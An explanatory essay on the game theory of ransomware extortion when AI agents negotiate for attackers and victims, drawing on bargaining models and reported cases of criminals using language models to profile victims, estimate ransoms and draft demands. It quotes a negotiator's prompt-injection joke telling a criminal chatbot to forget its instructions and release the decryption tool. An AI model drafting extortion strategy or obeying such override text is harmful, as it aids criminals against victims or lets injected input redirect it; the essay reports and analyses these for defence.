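# Bargaining between an attacker's AI and a defender's AI

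## What the two agents bargain over and how far the bargaining is automated

In cyber extortion, an attacker breaks into an organisation's computers, takes control of its data or systems, and demands money. The best-known tool is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be opened without a key the attacker holds. A note left on the machines usually directs the victim to a private chat page, where the two sides haggle, sometimes for weeks, and the price usually falls. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 incidents that the security company's Unit 42 team handled in 2025. The median opening demand was $1.5 million, and the median payment, among victims who paid, was $500,000. Where the two sides negotiated, the price fell by a median of 61%. These victims could hire a large security firm, and smaller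 ones may fare differently.

Until recently, people did all of this bargaining. A ransomware group often rents its software to affiliates, criminals who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds, and one of these affiliates runs the chat. The victim answers through a manager or a hired negotiator. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now advise either party, draft its messages or reply on its behalf. The attacker's agent is the software that negotiates for the extortionist, and the defender's agent is the software that negotiates for the victim. "Attacker" and "defender" alone mean the people or organisations behind the software.

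### Locked data and stolen data

A victim whose files are locked has no reason to doubt the threat, because the harm continues until the files are unlocked, even if the attacker does nothing more. The victim can't be sure, though, that the attacker will send a key after payment or that the key will work. Attackers commonly decrypt a sample file to prove that they can, which reduces this doubt before payment, and the victim finds out soon after paying whether the rest will open.

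A stolen copy gives the attacker a different kind of leverage. The victim's systems may be running normally, and no harm follows until the attacker publishes or sells the copy. Doing so takes some effort and may earn nothing, so the victim may doubt that the attacker would bother. The attacker's promise to delete the data is also doubtful, and no sample can support it, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. Even after the victim pays, the attacker can come back with a second demand. Palo Alto Networks estimates that attackers kept their word in 68% of the 2025 cases in which they made a promise. But that count includes attackers "allegedly" deleting stolen data, so the rate of real deletion could be much lower.

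Many attackers both lock the data and threaten to publish a copy, a practice known as double extortion. But attackers are shifting towards theft alone. Encryption featured in 78% of the extortion cases that Palo Alto Networks handled in 2025, down from between 89% and 96% in the previous four years, while data theft stayed near its usual level at 57%. One likely reason is that about 41% of victims could restore their systems from backup without paying, which makes locking files much less effective but doesn't reduce the threat of publication.

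Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* cites figures from other firms that show the same trend. Google saw data theft and extortion rise from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025, and the cyber insurer Resilience saw extortion without encryption rise from 49% to 65% of incidents between the first and second halves of 2025. These figures are so far apart that the two firms cannot be measuring the same thing, so only the upward trend is worth much. If the trend continues, more and more negotiations will concern a threat that the attacker must choose to carry out and a promise that the victim cannot verify.

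### The terms of the game

The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if the talks fail. In the example used throughout, the defender then loses 100 (the units could be thousands of dollars) and the attacker gets 20, say by selling the stolen copy to another criminal. The attacker will therefore accept no less than 20 in a deal.

That outcome sets each side's limit, called its reservation value. The defender will pay at most 100, and the attacker will take no less than 20. The prices between the two form the bargaining range, and both sides prefer any price inside it to no deal. At a price *p*, the defender gains 100 − *p* compared with no deal, and the attacker gains *p* − 20. The two gains add up to 80 whatever the price, and this total is the surplus. At 60, the midpoint of the range, each side gets half of it. Nothing in the example so far determines whether they will settle at 60,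 or settle at all.

The 100 covers only the loss that a deal would avert if it were kept, which can be far less than the full cost of the breach. The victim owes fees to investigators and lawyers whether or not it pays the attacker. Unit 42 argue that reporting deadlines, 72 hours under Europe's data-protection law and four days under American securities rules, help attackers by hurrying victims into a settlement. They may well do so, but the victim must still report the breach after paying. The surplus from a deal also exists only because the breach has already happened. A deal at 60 leaves the defender 40 better off than no deal, but 60 worse off than if nobody had attacked it. A rule that makes settlement easier can therefore help current victims but also create future ones by making attacks profitable.

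Neither side sees the other's number. A defender with good backups might lose only 30 without a deal, which shrinks the range to prices between 20 and 30. If it would lose only 15, no price is acceptable to both sides. The attacker usually cannot tell which kind of defender it faces. Game theorists call what only one side knows private information, and much of the talk in a real negotiation is an attempt to discover, hide or fake it.

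### Working back from the last move

Game theorists use backward induction to work out whether a threat is credible. They start at the last decision in the game and work out what the player making it would gain from each option. Then they step back to the decision before, where the player can foresee that last choice.

In a simple three-move game over stolen data, the attacker demands 60, the defender pays or refuses, and the attacker then does the harm or relents. Assume that payment reliably ends the matter. If the defender refuses, the attacker can sell its copy for 20 or walk away with nothing, so it will sell. This makes the threat credible, meaning that the defender has reason to expect the attacker to carry it out after a refusal. Refusing costs the defender 100 and paying costs 60, so it pays. But the attacker can foresee that the defender would pay anything below 100, so it should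 demand 99 instead of 60. The result is this lopsided because the rules allow one demand and no reply. If the defender can make a counter-offer that the attacker must answer, the price can fall a long way.

A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it passes this test at every decision, including decisions that nobody ends up facing. The test rules out bluffs, which are threats that their maker would not want to carry out.

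If payment doesn't end the matter, the attacker can also choose between harming and relenting after being paid. The table shows what each side ends up with in this case after a demand of 60. In one version, a buyer offers 20 for the data. In the other, there is no buyer, and publishing the data brings the attacker trouble and risk equivalent to losing 5.

| After a demand of 60 | Defender | Attacker, with a buyer | Attacker, without a buyer |
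|---|---|---|---|
| Defender refuses, attacker harms | −100 | 20 | −5 |
| Defender refuses, attacker relents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender pays, attacker harms anyway | −160 | 80 | 55 |
| Defender pays, attacker relents | −60 | 60 | 60 |

With a buyer, the attacker's threat to sell the data is believable, but its promise not to sell after being paid is worthless. Selling leaves it with 20 instead of nothing after a refusal, and 80 instead of 60 after a payment. Since the attacker sells either way, paying achieves nothing and the defender should refuse. Without a buyer, the attacker would keep a promise not to publish, but its threat to publish is empty because publishing only costs it money, so the defender should still refuse.

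Locking a victim's files makes the attacker's threat credible, but does not by itself make its promise to unlock them credible. If the victim refuses to pay, the harm continues without the attacker doing anything. If the victim pays, sending a working key takes a little effort and brings in no more money, so an attacker who cared only about this one victim would have no reason to send it. This is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a kept deal to no deal, but they may still fail to reach one because the attacker gains by breaking it later and cannot bind itself not to.

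By this reasoning, a one-off extortion between two clear-headed players should end without a payment. Yet victims do pay, and in large amounts, so something outside the three moves must explain why. It could be the attacker's reputation with future victims, or a victim's mistake about what the attacker will do. Most of the argument about AI negotiators is about this missing factor and whether software would strengthen or replace it.

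### What changes when software bargains

Replacing the human negotiators with software would leave the numbers in the table unchanged but alter the conditions of the bargaining, starting with its timing. An agent can answer in seconds at any hour. A human victim who holds out for ten days shows, by enduring the disruption, that it can manage without its files. A ten-second pause gives no such evidence, so agents would have to delay their replies deliberately for waiting to convey any information. People may still set the pace on the victim's side. Grayson North, a threat-intelligence consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, told IT Brew for *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) that his team's replies to a chatbot would probably follow standard messages that the client had approved.

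Software also removes the limit on how many victims one criminal can negotiate with. James Turgal, who advises company boards for the security firm Optiv, told IT Brew that automation lets attackers negotiate at scale, around the clock and in languages other than their own. If seeing a negotiation through costs the attacker 10 in labour, it needs a price of at least 30 to clear its floor of 20. Automation that cuts the labour cost to almost nothing lowers that price to about 20. More cases then have a price that both sides can accept, including those with small victims. An attacker with hundreds of open negotiations can also more easily let one fail in order to build a reputation for firmness.

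Unlike a human negotiator's strategy, an AI agent's strategy is stored in a file. Its owner can run a thousand identical copies of the agent, and an opponent who obtains the file can practice against it before negotiating. In principle, one side could also show the other its agent's code to prove what the agent will do after a refusal or a payment. The code would then act as a commitment device, which binds an agent in advance to an action or a rule. So far this idea is theoretical. A victim negotiating with a criminal's chatbot sees only the messages and cannot check what program wrote them or whether a person is about to take over.

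A bargaining model in which each agent perfectly pursues its owner's interest leaves out the ways an agent can fail its owner. The attacker wants money, but the agent produces whatever text its training and instructions make likely, and that text may not serve the attacker's goal. North joked to IT Brew about telling a chatbot to forget everything it had heard and hand over the decryption tool for a penny. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and North added that he would not recommend it. An agent can also fail without being tricked. In the JadePuffer attack, which a language model carried out after a human had set it up, the ransom note gave a Bitcoin address familiar from online tutorials and, as ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports, no payment could have recovered the data. Defenders run a similar risk. Moty Cristal, who negotiates with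 ransomware gangs for the incident-response firm Sygnia, warned in eSecurity Planet's *Don’t Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say* that AI tends to miss human emotion, and that a negotiation can escalate as a result.

### How far automation has gone

To judge a reported case of "AI negotiation", a reader needs to know who sends the messages and who sets the price. The chatbot of a ransomware group called Global is the closest on record to a working attacker's agent. Someone using the alias "$$$" announced the group on a Russian criminal forum in June 2025 to recruit affiliates. *GLOBAL GROUP* (Büyükkaya, 2025), a report for the security firm EclecticIQ, noted the group's AI-driven negotiation service. A second firm, Picus Security, did so a week later, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports Picus's findings.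 When a victim reached the group's negotiation page, a chatbot opened the talks. The page offered to decrypt one sample file for free and displayed a running timer. Picus analysts read transcripts in which the demand reached 9.5 bitcoin, about $1 million at the time, with mounting threats to publish. Affiliates could watch the talks from a phone, set the deadlines and step in. By this account, the software could conduct a negotiation with no person present, while people kept control of the terms.

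It is uncertain how much of the bargaining the chatbot did. Picus judged Global to be a new name for two older operations, with few new features, and a group recruiting affiliates has an incentive to oversell its product. Quorum Cyber, another security firm, considered the chatbot a significant step "if operational as advertised". In August 2025, Turgal told IT Brew that a few attackers were using such systems. North, also interviewed, had seen messages that read like a language model's work but had not yet encountered the chatbot tactic. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, has since described Global as defunct. The transcripts are good evidence that victims used the page, but weaker evidence of which lines a model wrote.

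Writing style doesn't reliably show whether AI wrote an attacker's messages either. In one extortion case, Unit 42's negotiators noticed that the replies hardly varied in tone, grammar, rhythm or speed. Palo Alto Networks says this is equally consistent with AI help and with plain templates, which criminals used long before chatbots. Broader claims come from companies that sell defences. After studying 7,061 ransomware victims, Securin (2026) announced that chatbots "now manage negotiations", but the same release said that operational decisions remained manual and that few campaigns depended on AI for anything critical. An analyst at another vendor, quoted in Fortra's *Hackers are using AI bots to scale ransomware negotiations* (2026), said that attackers use AI for volume and keep human operators for complex or valuable victims. That would make commercial sense, since a mistake by the software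 would lose the most money where the ransom is largest. Neither claim comes with a count of automated negotiations.

The evidence is firmer for AI that plans or advises while a person does the talking. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to adjust extortion strategy based on the stolen data. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks described a much cruder case. An unskilled intruder had stolen sensitive data but didn't know how to make money from it, so the intruder asked a language model for an extortion plan with deadlines and pressure tactics. The intruder then recorded a video threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script word for word from a screen. The researchers named the practice "vibe extortion", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*.

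In that case, the model wrote an opening and a person delivered it, so no software bargained. The plan did not change what the intruder stood to gain by publishing, so by the reasoning of the three-move game, it did not make the threat more credible. The plan may still have changed what the victim believed. Clumsy messages used to suggest that an extortionist was an amateur, but now an amateur can easily produce a fluent script.

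A case closer to real bargaining involved a large Israeli company. According to Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company*, Russian hackers stole about half a million files and had an AI agent read them. The agent estimated that the company could afford roughly $500,000 and helped draft a demand for that sum. The company's representative replied that his manager would never approve such a figure, that experts put the usual cost of this kind of attack at $60,000 to $80,000, and that he was willing to negotiate. The hackers gave the reply to the agent, which interpreted it as a sign that the company would bargain and advised them how to present the payment in their next message. The software therefore assessed the victim, proposed the price and interpreted the counter-offer, while people decided what to send. The agent's estimate, however, measured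 only what the company could afford. That caps the company's reservation value, but the more important figure is what it would lose without a deal, and accounts and bank details are a poor guide to that loss.

Such estimates have become cheap. ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*, a Finnish report on research by Cybernews, describes a server that an affiliate of the Gentlemen ransomware group had left open to the internet. It held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies, along with an AI agent that did most of the work of the attacks. The affiliate had stopped encrypting files and only stole them. The agent compiled a report from the stolen material for use in pressuring each victim and estimated how large a ransom the victim might agree to. The language model's fees came to between $0.40 and $4 per company. Lawfare recounts that another group, FulcrumSec,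 told journalists it had used a team of AI agents to analyse what it stole from the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Break-ins are also becoming partly automated. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack that a human operator and an AI agent carried out together, the first such hybrid that his company, Bitdefender, had investigated.

On the victim's side, negotiators have so far used AI for advice. The clearest example is a tool at the incident-response firm Surefire Cyber that helps human negotiators with the wording and timing of their messages, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κυβερνοεκβιασμός* (2026). A September 2025 commentary in SC Media said that defenders could now use bots to engage or stall an extortionist, but there are no reported cases of this.

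As of late 2026, no extortion negotiation with AI on both sides has been publicly documented. In the documented cases, attackers with AI help negotiated with people, or a victim's negotiator used AI help against a gang whose own methods are unknown. Two AI-assisted sides may already have negotiated without anyone noticing, because firms that negotiate for victims keep their cases confidential and neither side has a reason to disclose that software is drafting its messages. Fully automated negotiation, in which two agents bargain from start to finish and each has authority to agree a price, has been studied only in theory and in the laboratory.

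### Where opinions divide

People who start from much the same game reach very different conclusions. Some hold that both sides gain enough from a deal for their agents to settle. Others reply that broken promises and hidden information will keep preventing deals, however quickly the agents negotiate. Theorists of cooperation between programs argue that software can bind itself to a deal in a way that a human criminal cannot. Their critics answer that an extortionist would want exactly this power to make binding commitments. Others care less about the price than about the damage, and would design agents so that a threat does less harm if the attacker carries it out. Still others say that the defender should never pay. Much of this disagreement depends on three questions of fact: whether attackers carry out their threats and keep their promises, which side learns more about the other when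 both use AI, and whether language models negotiate as the mathematical models assume.

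## The view that both sides gain enough to settle

In the running example, the two sides lose a surplus of 80 if their agents fail to agree, so both have a reason to settle. An agent that serves its owner has no reason to walk away from a price inside the bargaining range, and software doesn't get tired or angry as a human negotiator can. On this view, most failed negotiations are mistakes, and better negotiators should make fewer of them.

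A surplus doesn't guarantee a deal, because each side could hold out for most of it. The case for settling also requires a reason for both sides to expect roughly the same terms. The economists John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein each offered a well-known one.

### Nash's even split

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other deal should leave both sides better off. Two sides in the same position should gain equally. If some deals that they would have passed over become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Nash proved that only one settlement meets all the conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

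At a price *p*, that product is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 20). It is 1,500 at a price of 50, 1,600 at 60 and 1,500 at 70. The product is highest at the midpoint, 60, so that is Nash's solution. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives an intuition for an even split: the side with the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough.

This solution depends heavily on the disagreement outcome. Suppose the defender has a backup that cuts its loss without a deal from 100 to 50. The bargaining range shrinks to prices between 20 and 50, and the midpoint drops from 60 to 35. The defender still pays, but the backup saves it 25.

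Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other without consent, which rules out extortion. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then split what they would gain by settling instead. When both care only about money, the price is half the sum of what the attacker would get and what the defender would lose if the talks failed. If the attacker threatens to sell the data for 20, which would cost the defender 100, the price is (20 + 100)/2, or 60. If it could instead threaten to publish everything, losing 5 itself and costing the defender 150, the price would be (−5 + 150)/2, or 72.5.

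The attacker would therefore choose the threat it would least like to carry out, expecting never to have to. But this works only if each side must carry out its chosen threat, as Nash assumed. An attacker free to reconsider after a refusal would sell the data for 20 rather than lose 5 by publishing it, so it cannot get the 72.5 without a commitment device.

### Rubinstein's price of impatience

Nash's conditions describe a good settlement and assume that no surplus is wasted, but they don't show how two self-interested bargainers would reach it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the bargaining process. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both sides value a gain less the later it comes. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a gain one round later is worth 90% of the same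 gain now, so a lower factor means less patience.

Let *x* be the attacker's share of the surplus when its agent makes the offer, and *y* the defender's share when its agent does. Write *a* for the attacker's discount factor and *d* for the defender's. The attacker's agent should offer just enough to make waiting pointless. By rejecting, the defender's agent could get *y* a round later, which is worth *dy* now, so 1 − *x* = *dy*. When the defender's agent makes the offer, the same reasoning gives 1 − *y* = *ax*. Together, the two equations give the first proposer's share:

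*x* = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium and that the other side accepts the first offer. Suppose the attacker's discount factor is 0.9 and the defender's is 0.8, because the defender's business is losing money every day. If the attacker's agent proposes first, it gets 0.2/0.28 of the surplus, or about 57 out of 80. Adding the attacker's floor of 20 gives a price of about 77. If the defender can keep working during the talks and its factor rises to 0.95, the price falls to about 48.

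This saving is separate from the one in Nash's solution, where the backup reduced what the defender would lose if the talks failed. Here the defender would lose just as much without a deal, but waiting does it less harm. In real attacks the attacker is usually the more patient side. Cartwright, Hernandez Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, point out that victims are almost always in a hurry to recover their files while criminals lose little by waiting, and that countdown timers presumably add to the pressure. Theft without encryption should weaken the attacker's advantage, since the victim's systems keep running.

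Rubinstein's formula also suggests that fast automated agents would remove the benefit of going first but not the benefit of being able to wait. The price is about 77 if the attacker's agent opens and about 71 if the defender's does, so going first is worth about 6 to the attacker. If the factors of 0.9 and 0.8 describe a wait of one day, and the agents can exchange thousands of offers in that day, the price is about 74 whoever opens. It stays above the midpoint of 60 because an hour's delay still hurts the defender more than the attacker.

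The prediction that the two sides will reach a deal is more robust than any prediction of the price, which depends heavily on how the cost of delay is modelled. Rubinstein also analysed bargainers who each pay a fixed amount per round. If a round costs the attacker 1 and the defender 3, an attacker's agent that proposes first takes the whole surplus, at a price of 100. If the costs are reversed, it gets a surplus of 1 and the price is 21. The advantage of proposing also depends on the model. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both sides publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share, and found that the advantage passed from the proposer to the responder.

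### Reputation as a reason to keep the deal

Nash and Rubinstein both assume that the two sides keep their deal, but the attacker in a one-off extortion may have no reason to. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a reason by adding reputation to a game over locked files. The victim pays or refuses, and the attacker then releases the files or deletes them. Releasing them takes slightly more work, since the attacker has to supply a working key. The attacker may also gain or lose two kinds of reputation, one for keeping promises (trust) and one for carrying out threats.

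The table applies the payoffs of Zhang and colleagues to a price of 60 and files worth 100 to the defender, with illustrative numbers for the rest. The attacker loses 2 by releasing the files and nothing by deleting them. If the defender refuses to pay, the attacker gains 6 in reputation for carrying out threats by deleting the files, or loses 6 by releasing them. In the last column, the attacker also gains 5 in trust by releasing files, or loses 5 by taking payment and deleting them.

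| At a price of 60 | Defender | Attacker, no trust at stake | Attacker, trust at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender pays, attacker releases | −60 | 58 | 63 |
| Defender pays, attacker deletes | −160 | 60 | 55 |
| Defender refuses, attacker releases | 0 | −8 | −3 |
| Defender refuses, attacker deletes | −100 | 6 | 6 |

When no trust is at stake, an attacker that has been paid gets 60 if it deletes the files and 58 if it releases them. The defender can foresee this, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the defender refuses to pay and the attacker deletes the files. When trust is at stake, a paid attacker gets 63 if it releases the files and 55 if it deletes them. The defender then does better to pay 60 than to lose 100, so "pay, release" is an equilibrium. In general, this requires that the trust gained by releasing plus the trust lost by deleting exceed the cost of releasing. The price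 must also be below both the value of the files and the most the victim can afford.

Since sending a key takes so little effort, a modest reputation is enough. For the deal to work, the attacker must also care about carrying out its threats. In the model, an attacker gains trust by releasing files even to a victim who refused to pay. If that gain were large enough, the attacker would release files without payment, so no victim would pay. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a reputation for carrying out threats is worth more to the attacker than trust.

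They then let the victim's losses mount while the two sides talk, which gives a reason to settle early. Suppose that the defender loses 10 in each round, up to a total of 100, and the attacker will take no less than 20. After eight rounds only 20 is left to save, so the seventh round is the last in which a deal is worth making. The attacker's agent proposes in odd rounds, and one can work backwards:

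- In round 7 it can demand 30, all that the defender still has to save.
- In round 6 the defender's agent must offer 30, because in this model waiting costs the attacker nothing.
- In round 5 the attacker's agent can demand 40, since settling now saves the defender another 10 of losses.
- By the same steps, it can demand 50 in round 3 and 60 in round 1.

The defender's best reply is to accept the 60 at once. It then loses 70 in all, including the 10 from the first round, instead of 100. If the attacker were willing to bargain down to almost nothing, its best opening demand would fall towards half the total loss, or 50 in this example.

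Shorter rounds help the defender in this example. If the agents negotiate ten times faster, so that each round costs the defender 1 instead of 10, the opening price is still 60 but the defender's total loss falls from 70 to 61. The attacker's income doesn't change. This is probably the best argument that automated bargaining would benefit victims, though it's a calculation from a model and no one has observed it in a real case.

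### A name for aggression

Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, found a different source of bargaining power, the fear that the kidnapper will lose control. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate his game in *Kidnapping model*. The kidnapper demands a ransom *D* and the hostage's family offers *C*. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage, even though he gains nothing by it. Selten set the probability of this at *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how aggressive the kidnapper is. An offer of half the demand therefore carries a risk of *a*/2.

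In the version that Cartwright and colleagues adapted to ransomware, the attacker destroys files instead. Suppose the defender would lose *W* if the files were destroyed and is considering offering 1 less than the demand, *D*. Offering less would save 1 but raise the risk of losing the files by *a*/*D*, and losing them costs *W* − *D* more than paying. The defender does best to pay in full as long as *a*(*W* − *D*)/*D* is at least 1. If the police have no chance of catching the attacker, the highest demand that meets this condition is *aW*/(1 + *a*).

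For a loss of 100, the attacker's best demand is then 20 if *a* is 0.25, 33 if *a* is 0.5 and 47 if *a* is 0.9. If *a* is zero, the attacker can't get anything, because the defender knows that an attacker with no other buyer would accept any offer above nothing. The attacker therefore gains from a reputation for acting against its own interest, but with no risk of arrest the formula never gives a demand above half the loss. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that an attacker who refused all counter-offers could get close to the victim's full loss. That is plausible, but it goes beyond their formula, in which a slightly low offer brings only a slight risk.

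An attacker can have a reputation for both aggression and keeping promises. In this model, it does best if it is known for destroying the files of victims who don't pay and returning the files of those who do. If errors leave the files lost after one payment in five, the attacker's best demand falls by a fifth. An attacker that could freely keep the money without returning the files would do even worse, because nobody would pay it.

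Cartwright and colleagues doubt that such a reputation is easy to build. A victim who writes on a forum that a gang destroyed its files may not mention whether it had paid, so readers can't tell whether the gang was punishing a refusal to pay or cheating a victim who had paid. Other criminals can also damage a gang's reputation. Publicity around two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread the message that paying was pointless, which hurt gangs that did return files.

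Larger ransoms make attacks harder to deter. In a second model in the paper, potential victims spend money on preventing attacks, and the attacker stays away only if its chance of failure is high enough. If a successful attack earns 33 and a failed one costs the attacker 1, at least 97% of attempts would have to fail. The paper considers prevention on this scale unlikely because sending more malicious emails costs so little.

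### What the case takes for granted

All of these models predict an early deal if both sides know each other's reservation values. Real ransomware talks can last for weeks, and the price usually falls along the way, neither of which fits a game in which the first offer is already the right one. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of known values by arguing that victims can infer a gang's minimum from its past cases, while the gang can estimate a victim's losses from public accounts or stolen files. They also design a private negotiation procedure for sides that keep their values hidden.

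Cartwright and colleagues show how a deal can fail when the attacker can't tell how much each victim would lose. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, that 40% of victims would lose 100 without their files and that the other 60% would lose 30. The attacker can demand 10, which everyone pays, or 33, which only the first group pays. Demanding 33 earns it about 13 per victim on average, compared with 10 for the lower demand, so it demands 33. The other 60% then refuse, even though neither side has made a mistake and both would have preferred a payment of 10 to no deal.

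Even two fully informed sides may delay settling if they can do more than exchange offers. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, changed Rubinstein's game so that the players also choose actions that affect each other while they disagree. If both players are patient enough, the game can have many equilibria, including some in which fully rational players delay and waste part of the surplus. An attacker can leak samples during the talks and a victim can restore its systems, so extortion looks more like this game than like Rubinstein's.

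The reputation argument also requires an attacker who expects to have more victims. Suppose that no later victim pays an attacker who has cheated once. An attacker who takes a ransom without unlocking the files saves 2 but loses 58 from every later victim, so it should keep its promise if its name has more than about a 3% chance of surviving until the next victim. If it has stolen data that a buyer would take for 20, cheating brings in 20 more today but costs 40 per later victim, because the attacker gets the sale price instead of a ransom of 60. The chance of survival must then be at least a third, or about 83% if only one secret sale in ten is discovered. Reputation can therefore make a promise to unlock files believable at a much lower chance of survival than a promise to delete a stolen copy.

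Few ransomware names last long. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that a typical strain might survive six months before the police close in, though its makers can release another. A new name is easy to adopt but has no record behind it. Global, the group with the negotiating chatbot, had taken a new name, and victims who thought it was a new group had no history by which to judge its promises.

In the basic case, the defender can only pay or bear the whole loss. Many victims have another option, such as rebuilding their systems, and its effect on the price depends on when they can use it. Nash's midpoint of 35 applies if the defender loses 50 whenever there is no deal. But if the defender must break off the talks to rebuild, at a cost of 50, the attacker's agent in Rubinstein's game with factors of 0.9 and 0.8 would lower its demand from 77 to 50, but no further. If rebuilding cost 90, the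 price would stay at 77, because the defender would never choose to leave.

A third option, recovering the files without a deal, can also appear after the attack. In 2014 an operation led by the US Justice Department and the FBI disrupted CryptoLocker, an early and very profitable strain of ransomware. Investigators found a database covering about 500,000 people, which allowed a website to be set up to help victims recover their files. Those who had refused to pay but kept their encrypted files could now get them back.

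## The view that broken promises and hidden information prevent a deal

The case for settling assumes that the attacker will keep the deal and that each side roughly knows the other's reservation value. Those who expect many negotiations to fail doubt both assumptions. On their view, even two agents that reason perfectly can lose the whole surplus of 80, because the defender can't trust the attacker to keep its promise and neither side can believe what the other claims.

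Political scientists developed this argument to explain wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people dividing $100 who can also fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Many splits would give both more than $30, leaving them better off than fighting would. Fearon asks why states ever fail to find such a split. Neither the lack of a world government nor each side's expectation of gaining from a war explains the failure, since a settlement on similar terms would spare both sides the losses of fighting.

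Fearon concludes that rational states fail to settle either because they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or because they face a commitment problem. He accepts that a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, could also cause a war, but this doesn't apply to a ransom, which can be any sum.

### What carries over from states to software

The comparison with states works because nobody enforces the bargain in either case. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the parties to a contract dispute often prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. States have no court that can hold them to a treaty, and a victim can't sue a ransomware gang for failing to delete a file.

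Other parts of the comparison with war fail. Both sides lose something in a war, while an attacker with a buyer for the data earns 20 when the talks collapse. Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. But when a defender pays a ransom up front, only the defender risks betrayal. The attacker has nothing to fear afterwards because the defender can't take the money back.

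Software negotiators do little to solve the commitment problem. The attacker's agent makes the promise, but the attacker holds the stolen copy, so even an honest agent's assurance can turn out to be false.

AI agents might do more to reduce disagreements caused by limited reasoning. Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If they differ only because the situation is too complicated for them, he attributes the difference to limited reasoning. Two agents built on the same language model and given the same files might well agree on what a leak would cost. In an extortion, though, the two sides hold different files, and each has reasons to keep some of them from the other.

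### How much a doubtful promise is worth

Let *p* now stand for the probability that the attacker does the harm if the defender refuses, and *q* for the probability that paying prevents the harm. Refusing costs the defender 100*p* on average. Paying costs the price plus 100(1 − *q*), because the harm may follow anyway. The defender does better to pay only if

price < 100(*p* + *q* − 1)

The expression in brackets is how much paying lowers the chance of harm. If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, paying cuts that chance from 90% to 10%, and the defender will pay up to 80. If *q* is only 0.6, paying cuts it to 40%, and the defender will pay at most 50, so a price of 60, the midpoint when the defender trusted the attacker completely, is too high. Palo Alto Networks estimated that attackers kept 68% of their promises. If that is right and *p* is still 0.9, the defender will pay up to 58.

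A deal is still possible at a ceiling of 50, because the attacker will accept 20 or more. Moderate distrust therefore reduces the most the attacker can get but doesn't prevent a deal. With *p* at 0.9, the bargaining range disappears when *q* falls to 0.3, because the defender's ceiling then equals the attacker's floor of 20.

Honest attackers drop out first at that point. An attacker who intends to delete the data after payment gives up a sale worth 20, so it won't accept less, but a cheat who intends to sell the copy anyway will accept any price. If victims can't tell the two apart and will pay no more than 15, only cheats will take their money, and a victim who realises this should pay nothing.

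### Why a stolen copy keeps the promise weak

A defender who pays for a decryption key soon learns whether it works, but a promise to delete data must hold for as long as the data could do damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the copy leaks, someone buys it, or the attacker returns with a new demand. An attacker who seems 90% reliable over one year is then about 59% reliable over five (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), and the most the defender should pay falls from 80 to about 49.

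Paying also leaves the attacker free to make another demand, and it now knows that the victim is able and willing to pay. The reasons for paying the first time may also justify paying again. If each payment leaves an even chance of another demand, a defender who always pays will pay twice on average, so it should refuse any single demand above half of what lasting silence would be worth to it.

Powell describes a similar trap between states. Some concessions, such as a strategic piece of territory, make the opponent stronger and so lead to further demands. He attributes both this problem and preventive war to the inability of a side that expects to be stronger later to promise not to use its strength. Bargaining can break down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from a deal. Stolen data differ in that the attacker can make another demand even if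 the payment leaves it only as strong as before.

Paying in instalments gives the attacker a reason to keep its word, because breaking it forfeits the next instalment. But Powell's reasoning also applies to the defender, which may not pay later instalments because its position improves as the data go stale. Suppose publication would cost the defender 100 this year but only 5 next year, and the defender can raise just 10 in cash now. It would promise another 30 next year, but by then it would pay no more than the 5 it had at stake. The attacker can count on only 15 in total, so it sells the data today for 20, although both sides would have preferred the two payments totalling 40.

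### Why the two sides can't simply reveal their limits

Even if the defender trusts the attacker completely, they must agree on a price when the attacker doesn't know how much the defender would lose without a deal. Fearon shows why the defender's agent can't lower the price just by saying that the backups are good and the loss would be small, if lying carries no penalty. If the attacker's agent lowered its demand whenever it heard this claim, every defender would make it. The attacker's agent therefore learns nothing from the claim and demands the same price whatever the defender says.

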